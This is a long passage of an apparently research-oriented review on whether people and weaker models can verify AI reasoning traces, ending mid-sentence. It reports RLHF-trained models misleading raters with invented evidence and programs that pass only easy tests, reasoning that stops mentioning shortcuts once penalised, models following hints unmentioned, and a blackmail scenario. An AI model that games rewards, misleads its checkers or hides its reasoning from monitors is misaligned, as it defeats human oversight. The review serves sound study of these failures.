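Instead of asking for a grade, researchers can give a trace to a weaker model and see what it does. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, call the model that writes the trace the thinker and the one that reads it the executor. They tested four thinkers with ten small executors on five sets of questions, and computed two scores:

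> reusability = 100 × (helped + harmed) ÷ questions the thinker got right
>
> verifiability = 100 × (matching answers) ÷ all questions

"Helped" counts questions that the executor got wrong alone but right with the trace. "Harmed" counts questions it got right alone but wrong after reading a deliberately corrupted version of the trace. "Matching answers" counts questions on which the executor, with the trace, gave the same answer as the thinker.

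Despite its name, this verifiability score measures how often the executor's answer matches the thinker's, not whether the executor checks the reasoning. If a thinker works out that the group needs 6 minibuses and the executor also says 6, the score goes up even though both are wrong. An executor that copies every answer scores 100, whereas a rater who accepts everything scores only 0.5 on Zhu and colleagues' measure. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that reusability also rewards persuasion, because a trace scores well if its corrupted version misleads the executor.

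The "harmed" count also depends on how often the thinker complies when told to corrupt its own trace. A later version of the study, which scores help and harm separately, found that DeepSeek-R1 often returned a correct trace instead, so it appeared less misleading than it might have if it had complied.

Aggarwal and colleagues, whose study had no human participants, compared these scores with accuracy using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average tau with accuracy was −0.53 for reusability and 0.20 for verifiability. With only four thinkers, even a complete reversal would occur by chance one time in 24, so the study can't establish that either score is unrelated to accuracy or opposed to it.

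#### Using a trace without checking it

A weaker model given a trace may solve a problem just by finding the answer in the trace. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave weaker models longer and longer parts of a trace. When the models had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first right answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point, so partial traces also helped them reason. Neither result shows that a model would reject a bad trace.

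*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) uses a similar method but rewards traces that help early on. Its score, transfer utility, is a weaker model's average accuracy as it sees more and more of the trace. Across about 84,000 traces from twelve models, more accurate models tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model came eleventh, although the third most accurate came first. The ranking stayed similar when the researchers left out parts of traces that already contained the answer, so the weaker model copying answers doesn't explain the ranking.

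Roytburg and colleagues also found that transfer utility partly predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning about maths and logic, but it was less useful for traces that relied on facts. This finding supports using transfer utility to choose traces for a weak model to monitor. To use it for human readers, researchers would still have to show that people and weak models have trouble with the same traces.

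#### Training a translator

Kim and Lee go further and train a model to write for a weaker one. In their decoupled version of the prover-verifier game, they first train a solver to get correct answers, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution without changing its answer. As in the original game, a small verifier judges the results, and the translator is also trained in a "sneaky" role.

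When the solver is right, the translator gets a higher reward for a rewrite that the verifier finds more convincing than average, and when the solver is wrong, it loses points for such a rewrite. The translator never has to solve the problem, so it can write clearly without becoming less accurate. On grade-school maths, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game. All of these models are small and old. Kim and Lee also note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap.

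They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but left human experiments to future work. Kirchner and colleagues tested people, but their prover both solved the problem and explained it, so their results may not apply to translated solutions. A human study would be simple to set up, because the solver's text and the translation are two versions of a solution with the same answer.

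## What happens when models are trained to win human approval?

Kim and Lee rewarded their translator for rewrites that a small verifier rated as convincing. In RLHF, developers reward a model for text that a reward model predicts people will like. Both methods train a model on a proxy, which can stop predicting accuracy after training even if it was a good predictor beforehand.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to problems like the minibus one, and 700 of them are right. Some end with a line that checks the answer, such as "Check: 4 × 12 = 48 seats, enough for 40 people." This line appears in 560 of the right solutions and 60 of the wrong ones. A reader in a hurry accepts only the solutions with a check line. This works quite well, because about 90% of the accepted solutions are right.

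A developer notices this and trains the model to write check lines. The model could earn more reward by solving more problems, but it is much easier to add a check line to every solution, whether or not the check works.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a check line | 62% | 100% |
| Solutions that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Solutions with a check line that are right | 90% | 70% |
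| Reader's false acceptance rate | 20% | 100% |
| Reader's false alarm rate | 20% | 0% |

The proxy has risen by 38 points, but the model is no better at maths. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Testing the check line on new readers and new solutions would not have revealed the problem if the model had produced all the solutions before training.

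The harm from this training depends on what else the model can do to raise its score. Some of the gain may come from correct answers if the model can learn to solve the other 300 problems, but otherwise all of it will come from making its answers more convincing.

### Raters against a trained model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real readers by comparing a model's outputs before and after RLHF on two tasks with known right answers.

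In the reading task, a small model based on Llama 2 was given a long passage from Pang and colleagues' collection and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. The team trained the model separately with two reward models. The "task-specific" one imitated people's judgements of such arguments. The "general" one learned from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

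In the programming task, another small model wrote programs to solve competition problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, an average of 34, but in training the model earned its reward if the program passed the two easiest. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because raters in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward matched the raters' verdicts almost as closely as the raters matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and more closely than the full set of tests did (0.49).

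The training did not use the raters' verdicts. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge the code and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and none of them judged the same question twice. The team had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with everything, so these raters were probably more careful than average.

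| Task | Wrong outputs accepted | All verdicts that were mistaken | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance, partly because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, which was a mistake whenever the answer was correct.

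The false acceptance rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each row. If each output got one verdict and the verdicts were independent, the increases have rough 95% intervals of 11 to 38, 10 to 37 and 5 to 32 points, so their sizes are uncertain but they are unlikely to be due to chance. Mistakes became more common for 71% of the raters in the first set-up, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result.

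#### Were raters just more trusting?

Raters might have accepted more wrong outputs only because the trained model made them readier to accept anything. The published figures allow a rough check. If half the answers are right both before and after training, as was nearly the case in the reading task:

> change in wrong answers accepted = change in approval + change in mistakes
>
> change in right answers accepted = change in approval − change in mistakes

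With the general reward, acceptance rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and by only 2 points for right ones. With the task-specific reward, it rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 for right ones. (The increases for wrong answers differ from those in the table because they cover all questions, not only those the model got wrong both times.) If the raters had only become more willing to accept answers, acceptance would have risen for both right and wrong answers. By this calculation, they had become worse at telling the two apart.

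The evaluators also kept trying after the model was trained. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the trained models misled people

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the reasons raters gave. Their examples are selected, so they show ways raters could be misled but not how often each one occurred.

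In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented after training was more convincing. One argument about open-access publishing supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, formatted as quotations. A rater agreed with it because the statement and the statistics seemed conclusive. The rater could have looked for the figures in the passage, but raters had only three minutes, which is too little time to read most of these passages in full.

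The model's arguments were also more consistent after training. Before, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which is easy to notice without checking any facts. The trained model defended the wrong answer throughout, and its errors about cause and effect were harder to see.

When checking programs, raters relied heavily on tests they wrote themselves. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem, but only the worse program fooled the rater. We would expect this from the reward, because the model was trained to pass simple tests, the same kind raters used to check its programs.

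The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters who couldn't follow the logic resorted to testing them. The programs contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the flawed programs in their study with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them (an AUC of 0.993). As with inserted errors, a method that works on deliberate faults may not work on faults that arise by themselves.

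#### Training on the right answers instead

To test whether the imperfect reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the answer key and the full set of tests. These models did become more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less.

The comparison supports the idea that the reward made the difference, though it is imperfect for the reading task. A model rewarded only for its choice of answer is not trained to improve its argument, and raters often marked these arguments "unsure", which counted as a rejection. Wen and colleagues also took the gain in accuracy as a sign that their training code worked. But scoring answers against a key doesn't require reading the passage, so this check could not have revealed a fault in the reward models' input.

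### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports such a fault in the original study. The researchers had planned to build on that study and found the problems when they ran its code.

During training, both reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story the question was about. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the story.

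The model being trained was also given too little of each story. The code cut each one off after 482 tokens, though the average passage is about 5,000 tokens long. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. It answered no for 86 to 88% of examples. GPT-4o chose the right answer from the full story at least 92% of the time, which suggests that it understood the stories. That doesn't directly test whether it could judge what was missing.

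So for most questions, the model was like the one in the check-line example that can't solve the other 300 problems. It could raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. But they also found that the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published pre-RLHF version chose B 88.5% of the time.

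They then repaired the set-up by giving both the model and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that can take in longer texts. They also made the model reason before answering, instead of choosing an answer first and justifying it afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

#### Which change made the difference?

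Because the rerun changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues tried another version that kept the newer model and the other improvements but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the story.

They also report that "reward hacking", in the sense of reward rising while accuracy falls, had already disappeared in this version. That result is less informative, because accuracy had fallen by only about two points in the original study, and a model that stays at chance while its reward rises could still be learning to persuade. The new instructions also made one kind of persuasion harder. They describe an automatic check that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, so a reward model that follows them should give less credit for invented evidence.

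Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups. They did not repair the version with the task-specific reward, which had the same gaps, or the programming task, which had milder faults. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens. That limit might have made the programs unreadable by pushing the model towards dense code, so the raters' habits are not the only possible cause.

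### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. People who supervise a model often can't read a long document to check each answer, so a reward model without the document is in a similar position. The first author pointed to earlier experiments on debate in which human judges hadn't seen the whole story either. As for the shortened stories, they replied that common training software cuts off long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

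The point about supervisors is reasonable but limited. Somebody who has three minutes for a long passage will miss most of it. But the study's raters could look things up in the passage, and the judges in the debate experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, whereas the reward models had neither the passage nor such help.

The reply is less convincing about the model's limited access to the story. A busy supervisor might approve a summary of a contract without reading the contract, but would normally give the model the whole contract. A developer who found that the model's input lacked the answer to most of its training questions would probably treat this as a bug, even if many developers have the same bug.

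Readers of the original paper could hardly have known about any of this. A table in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model saw the beginning of it, so the omission looks like shorthand.

### What is left of the finding?

The reading task no longer gives good support to the paper's main claim, that ordinary RLHF unintentionally makes people easier to mislead. Neither the model nor the reward model could find out the answer in that task, which isn't ordinary. In the one case where Chandna and colleagues fixed this, training made the model much more accurate. The 24-point increases therefore aren't good estimates of what RLHF does to commercial models.

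Nobody has rerun the human experiments. Raters judged real outputs, and their judgments were checked against a reliable answer key. They accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained than before. The faults in the code explain why the model learned to write such arguments, but the raters still made these mistakes. This may be the more useful finding for measuring verification, because the same kind of rater, with the same questions and the same three minutes, can have a false acceptance rate of 41% or 65% depending on how the model was trained.

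We don't know whether the repaired model would fool people more or less often. It was right more often, but its remaining wrong answers might have been at least as persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to show those wrong answers to people.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid annotators. Other evidence is suggestive at best. Zhu and colleagues' model judges accepted solutions more readily after preference training, and people in Kirchner and colleagues' small pilot seemed to get worse at catching sneaky solutions. Nobody seems to have measured false acceptance before and after RLHF in a realistic set-up with a current model.

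### Penalising what a model admits

Training can also make another proxy unreliable, which is how often a model mentions shortcuts in its reasoning trace. People rely on this proxy when they read a trace to find out whether the model took a shortcut. A shortcut here means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

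*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run. But features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

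If those features track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The problem grew, with unmentioned shortcuts becoming about four times as common, but a team that counted suspicious words would have thought it had more than halved. The number of shortcuts the model did mention fell by only about 10% on this estimate, so it may have discussed them more briefly or in milder terms.

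In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from one small run and one comparison. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which models often learn without such a penalty. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

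Other companies have made similar mistakes, with less visible results. OpenAI found that its grader models had been able to read the reasoning in some training runs, including 1.5% of the attempts graded for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It looked for damage and found none it could measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), by the safety research group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and considers the evidence moderately strong because it rules out a large effect. The review also notes that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning to graders in 8% of training episodes for several models.

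But OpenAI's tests could have missed a small effect. Redwood Research gives a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a harmful goal in one in a thousand of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the score only in those traces. That is about 15 per million attempts. (The review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and OpenAI's overall score for how well the model's reasoning can be monitored wouldn't change.

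Training acted more directly on the reasoning in Google's run, which penalised talk of shortcuts, than in OpenAI's, where graders could see the reasoning but seem to have given it little weight. Redwood Research warns that even weak pressure may add up, because the companies' training runs are much larger than the experiments used to study it.

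## Does checking the steps show how the model reached its answer?

In Google's accidental training run, the model seems to have taken more shortcuts while mentioning fewer of them. Someone reading its traces could have judged every sentence correctly without learning that the model had taken a shortcut.

A reader can misjudge which steps the model relied on, even when the trace leaves nothing out. Researchers have no answer key for those steps, so they have to change or remove a step and see what the model does next.

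### Removing one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed sentences from traces and tested whether readers could predict which removals mattered. They used 30 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 grade-school maths problems. They picked a "target" sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again with everything else in place. If M is the model, q is the question and s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, an earlier sentence s꜀ counts as a cause of the target when:

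> M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

The sign ≉ means that the two new sentences differ in meaning. A language model rated the similarity of each pair out of 10. A rating of 2 or lower counted as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and the team excluded the cases in between. The model being tested always wrote its most likely continuation, so only the deletion could alter the result. The team never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would write it again.

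Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause. As a hint, participants also saw how the new sentence began after the deletion.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres he runs. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Without the cause, the model starts a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find". The options are:

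- A, a remark that James is doing sprints;
- B, a restatement of the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres;
- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step";
- D, "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the natural choice because it contains the 60 metres. The model could presumably still get the 60 metres from the question.

Participants got 29.0% of the questions right on average, and guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. By our calculation, the 95% interval for these 50 questions is about 27 to 31%, so people did slightly better than chance. They averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance. Each model supplied only about 25 questions, though, and the significance test didn't allow for some questions being harder than others, so a few unusual questions could explain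 part of the gap.

Majority votes did somewhat better. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right 10 times (40%). The paper's introduction and results give this figure, but its abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. Chance alone would produce 10 or more right answers about 7% of the time. Across all 50 questions, the most popular answer was also right 40% of the time, which chance would rarely produce (p ≈ .01). The participants' consensus therefore contained some information, although Levy and colleagues call it a "shared illusion".

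Neither background nor effort made a clear difference. People with a science or engineering background averaged 28% and others 30%. People who already knew about reasoning traces did no better than others, nor did people who expected to do well. Participants spent 52 seconds on a typical question, and spending longer didn't help (p = .75).

### What did the test count as a cause?

The low scores could mean that people misread the traces, or that deleting one sentence is a poor way to find out what a model relied on. Three of the questions on which most participants agreed suggest that both are possible:

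| Target sentence | Most popular choice | Labelled cause | New sentence without the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20. | And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. | Seattle has 20 sheep. | So if I can figure out how many sheep Charleston has… |
| Wait, is that right? | So, 60% of $5 is 0.6 × 5 = $3. | Okay, let's see. | Therefore, the total cost should be… |
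| So, 16 divided by 4 is 4. | Let me calculate 25% of 16. | Let me calculate 25% of 16. | So, 25% of 16 is 0.25… |

In the sheep question, people chose a fact that the multiplication needs. That fact also appears in the problem and in the sentence just before the target, so deleting one copy leaves two. The test can show that the model didn't need that copy, but not that it answered without using the fact.

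Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar difficulty in *Thought Branches*, where they studied models deciding whether to blackmail an executive in a fictional company. When they replaced a sentence and let the model continue, the same idea often came back later, so they kept resampling until it no longer did. All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important when measured by a single replacement, but sentences that set out a plan had more effect than the rest once the ideas no longer came back.

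The other two questions in the table raise a different problem. In the last one, about a dance class, the model works out a quarter of 16 with or without the deleted sentence, and only the method differs. In the question about glasses, the trace had already reached the correct total of $64 before the target. Removing "Okay, let's see" made the model go straight to its conclusion instead of pausing to check. Levy and colleagues set a strict cut-off to exclude rewordings and found no mistakes in 200 ratings they reviewed by hand. But they compared only the next sentence, so a thought that appears one sentence later can count as a change.

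Because the test always takes the most likely continuation, a trivial deletion can also change the result when two continuations, such as double-checking and concluding, are almost equally likely. Sampling many continuations would show whether the probabilities had changed much.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 continuations from each point in 20 traces. They compared the results with those from a second method, which blocks the model's attention to one sentence and measures the effect on later ones. The two methods agreed only weakly about which sentences affect which, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The methods measure partly different things, since blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones. The answer key for a test of human readers could therefore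 depend on the method used.

Still, the strange answer to the sprint question may not be an accident. In Bogdan and colleagues' resampling experiments, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than calculations did. A sentence like "Let me break this down" may determine what the model does next, even though it looks like filler to a reader.

Levy and colleagues' result is good evidence that people can't predict the effect of removing one sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand which information the model used.

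### Could experts or trained readers do better?

Levy and colleagues recruited educated members of the public, not people who study reasoning models. We know of no study that has trained people for this task and retested them, but two studies have used language models as the readers.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure how much a step matters by its advantage:

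> advantage = chance of reaching the same final answer after the step − chance just before it

They estimated each chance by having the model continue from that point 50 times. In one geometry solution, two sentences that look almost equally important on the page had different effects. The chance didn't move when the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, but it rose from about 52% to 94% when the model later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A.

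A step can also be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero. If a model would do the division in the minibus problem every time, writing it down doesn't change the odds, even though the answer depends on it.

Only about 2% of steps in the main test had a clear effect. Du and colleagues trained models to find these steps, then looked at the 0.5% of steps that the better models ranked highest. Among those, 55 to 60% had a clear effect in solutions with wrong answers, compared with only 8 to 16% in solutions with right answers. The first figure is close to the best that the noisy labels allow, while the second is far below it. Part of the gap may come from an easy clue, because the model that wrote the solutions often seemed to invent a wrong answer at the very end.

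Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort steps into those a reasoning model needed and those it could do without. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on the reasoning model's internal activity were right at least 80% of the time. The labels came from a method that also uses the reasoning model's internal signals, which may have favoured the probes, though the team repeated the test with other labels as a control.

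These results suggest that training could help people find the error in a wrong solution, but may help them much less to see what made a correct one succeed. People may use different clues from models, so only a human study could confirm this.

### Do traces mention what changed the answer?

Even a highly skilled reader cannot find an influence that the trace omits. To measure how often traces omit an influence, researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then check whether the trace mentions the hint.

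*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was highest for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%) and lowest for hints that the model had given the same answer before (35.5%).

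The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords and counted any match as an acknowledgment, which put the overall rate at 82.6%. For hints that cited a Stanford professor, the main method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. A trace can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

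Young cites much lower rates from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for the judge. All of these figures depend on the test as well as the model.

People who see only the displayed answer learn even less. In Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions and models, found that the trace and the answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. The rate was 19.6% for one model and 94.7% for another.

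Hints placed in the question may also make models look more open about what influenced their answers than they are in ordinary work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, such as their political views. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models less often said they had decided to tailor the answer when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They also said so less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they had a summary.

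A model can follow a hint without mentioning it and without writing anything false that a reader could catch. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces that followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They gave the same model longer and longer parts of each trace without the hint, and it became more likely to choose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. Across the wider set of traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a recheck, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A reader who checks sentences one by one is unlikely to notice that a recheck is missing.

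### Unreadable traces

Some traces may be impossible to check because they turn into gibberish. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported such traces from DeepSeek-R1 on difficult science questions, but the evidence for that model has not held up well. GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility, with higher scores for less readable text. According to nostalgebraist's *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, Jose's paper gives an average score of 4.30, with 29.4% of traces scoring 7 or more.

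The rerun used the same code, but a different company hosted the model. The average fell to 2.28, and no trace scored above 5. The model also answered 40.5% of the questions correctly, up from 36.6%. On the questions where the original traces had been least readable, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. The first host had probably set the model up badly.

Jose evidently wrote a reply accepting that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims, and adding that the grader had also given high scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. Jose still maintains that models can get some use out of unreadable text, which the rerun didn't test. The episode is also a warning that a legibility score can depend on the company running the model as well as on the model itself.

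### Finding errors and explaining the process

*State over Tokens* uses an example to distinguish correct steps from a correct account of the process. Suppose a program computes the first six Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), building each from the earlier ones. A reader can confirm that every number is right without learning how the program calculated it. Now suppose the program adds 10 to each number before storing it and subtracts 10 before using it. Its written steps would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader would mark every step wrong, although the program still gets the right final answer, 42.

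A high score for finding errors therefore doesn't show that readers know how a model reached its answer. People using Zhou and colleagues' interactive graph usually found the faulty step in solutions to grade-school problems, but Levy and colleagues' participants, who read traces about similar problems, barely beat chance at identifying causes. The size of the gap means little because the people and texts differed. Still, a company couldn't use the first result to claim that its users understand the model's process.

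Understanding the process also doesn't show that someone can find errors. A reader who got all 50 of Levy and colleagues' questions right could still miss that 40 ÷ 12 isn't 3.5. A trace can contain both an acknowledgment that the model followed a professor's hint and a mistake in the algebra. A company that wants to claim its reviewers can both find errors and tell how the model reached its answer needs to test them on solutions with known errors, and separately on answers where the company knows what influenced the model.

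## How should a study be designed so that its result can be trusted?

Suppose a company wants to know whether people accept fewer of its model's wrong answers when the solution is displayed along with the answer. In the closest published study, by Palod and colleagues, seeing the reasoning trace barely changed how many wrong answers people accepted, but the study was too small to detect even a fairly large effect. The company could keep much of the study's design and run it at a larger scale.

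| Choice | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | High-school graduates, judging problems too hard for them | People who can solve a problem can judge the answer without the solution |
| Items | 100 wrong and 100 right answers to entrance-exam problems | One or two odd problems can't decide the result |
| Source of errors | The model's own mistakes | Nobody knows whether people catch inserted errors equally often |
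| Base rate | Four wrong and four right answers per person | Everyone provides evidence about both kinds of mistake |
| Time limit | Five minutes per answer, with timeouts recorded separately | A tight limit would penalise long solutions |
| Incentives | A fixed fee plus a bonus for each correct verdict | Without a bonus, the easiest strategy is to accept everything unread |
| Baseline condition | A second group sees only the question and answer | The company needs to know how people do without the solution |
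| Main outcome | False acceptance rate | The company's question is about wrong answers |

The company should ask readers whether the final answer is correct, because their responses can be checked against the exam's answer key. It should also publish the false alarm rate, which is how often readers reject correct answers, in case seeing the solutions only makes them more likely to reject any answer.

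A study that asks raters how confident they are should set its bonuses carefully, because bonuses can reward raters for overstating their confidence. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues paid raters who gave a verdict with 100% confidence $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, and paid $2 for "unsure". A rater who thought their verdict was as likely to be wrong as right could expect $5 for claiming certainty and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

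### How many judgements does it need?

Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers in the baseline condition, and the company would change its product if the solution lowered this to 40%. The study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the fall is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of judgements needed in each condition is roughly:

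> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here n is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 judgements of wrong answers per condition. Judgements of right answers don't count towards this total.

The formula assumes that all judgements are independent, but someone who accepts one wrong answer is probably readier than average to accept the next. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a treatment on groups of patients. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the usual correction, called the design effect, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them:

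> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person judges four wrong answers and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, and the company needs about 500 judgements, or 125 people, per condition. The 0.1 is a guess that a pilot study should check. If ρ were 0.3, the company would need about 183 people per condition. With ρ at 0.1, asking each person to judge 20 wrong answers would cut the number from 125 to 56, but in a study with as many right answers as wrong ones, each person would have to judge 40 solutions.

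Most published studies are smaller than this. Zhou and colleagues collected about 280 judgements of flawed solutions for each display format. Palod and colleagues collected about 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition, and Zhu and colleagues about 76. Wen and colleagues collected about 100 for each version of a model, and Lim and colleagues only 24 for the plain format. Kirchner and colleagues, the exception, collected nearly 16,000 judgements in total, but from only 75 people.

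With 100 judgements per condition and the same design effect, a study has about a 24% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. The fall would have to be more than 20 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So a study like Palod and colleagues' could easily miss an effect that would matter to the company.

### The answers are a sample too

The company wants to know about the wrong answers its model will give next month. The wrong answers in the study are a sample of those, just as the readers are a sample of its users. If the study has only a few wrong answers and the solution to one of them happens to make the mistake obvious, solutions may seem to help in general when only that one did.

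Clark warned psychologists in 1973 that the items in a study are a sample, just as the people are. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reports that researchers still seldom allowed for this decades later. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that ignoring either sample can produce far too many false positives. It also shows that if the number of items stays fixed, adding people often raises power only up to a limit, which can be well below 100%.

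The company's study has such a limit. Suppose the solution lowers acceptance by 10 points on average, but this effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 15 points. It might lower acceptance by 25 points for one answer and raise it by 5 for another. If each answer gets the same number of judgements in both conditions, then:

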